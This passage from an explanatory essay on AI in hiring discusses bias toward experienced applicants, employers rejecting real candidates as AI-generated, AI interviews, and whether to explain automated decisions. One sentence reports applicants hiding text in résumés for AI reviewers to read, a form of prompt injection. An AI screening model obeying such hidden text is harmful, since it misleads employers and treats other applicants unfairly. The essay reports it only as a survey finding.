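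Relying on track records can harm newcomers most. Qian and Yu describe a theoretical paper by Ashlagi and colleagues (2026) in which a firm puts more weight on experience as AI makes application materials less informative. The firm then rejects inexperienced people who would have done well. Retraining would make this worse, because people who never get a first job never produce the record that could correct the model. In the same theory, a fairly cheap test between the application and the full evaluation gives these applicants another chance. The two-track rule also gives people with weaker CVs a chance, but only if they are skilled at producing reports.

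### Real candidates rejected as fake

Suspicion of AI-written applications can lead employers to reject real candidates. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, in which 90% of employers believed they had turned away real candidates because an application looked fake or AI-generated, and 34% said they often did so. Kitson's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (2026) gives the first figure as 89% among the 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland. A quarter had seen applicants hide text in a résumé for AI reviewers to read.

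The survey comes from Greenhouse, which sells hiring software and recommends AI voice interviews as the solution. From Day One's *Building Trust in Hiring* reports that Greenhouse also partners with the identity company CLEAR to verify candidates. The 90% figure counts employers, not candidates, so it would be the same whether each employer had wrongly rejected one person or a thousand. Employers are also guessing, because they rarely find out who was behind an application they dismissed as fake. A random audit could measure how many were real people. An employer that telephoned 384 of the applicants it had rejected as fake, and reached them all, would know the share of real people to within 5 percentage points.

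Many employers have responded with more interviews. In the survey, 57% had added another human interview and 52% already used structured AI interviews. Greenhouse's chief executive argues that human interviews can't close the gap when only three in 100 applications reach one. Among employers using AI interviews, 40% said they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed. That would be a real benefit, but these employers were evaluating a product they had bought, which may have biased their answers.

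An AI interviewer that scores answers is another triage model, and candidates can read out answers that a language model wrote. Greenhouse advises that a recruiter review the scores before anyone advances or is declined. This review helps with accountability, but it doesn't produce an independent label.

Candidates may also leave. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), a survey of 2,950 job seekers, 38% had abandoned a hiring process because it included an AI interview, and 70% said nobody had clearly told them in advance that AI would evaluate them. Kitson reports a much lower figure for the UK and Ireland, where 8% of job seekers said they would turn down any interview run by AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who has walked away from one AI interview might not refuse them all.

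### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

Rejected applicants often want to know why, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Institutions worry that explanations will teach applicants to game the model.

Simulations by Xie and colleagues suggest that secrecy offers less protection than it seems to. Secrecy also favours people who can pay a consultant with many clients.

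How much harm an explanation does depends on what the model rewards. If researchers learn that a demonstration didn't run, they have to produce one that does, which is what the institution wants. But an applicant who is told that a letter lacked certain phrases will add them. If explaining a criterion would ruin it, the criterion is probably a weak proxy that applicants will discover anyway. A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria and give each person the main reasons for the decision, but keep private the exact weights and which cases will be audited next.

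Explanations also make appeals possible, and a successful appeal supplies a correct label for a wrongly rejected case, which training data usually lack. Appeals can't replace random audits, because the people who appeal tend to be confident, well advised or especially angry. Retraining only on their cases would leave out everyone who gave up after the first rejection.
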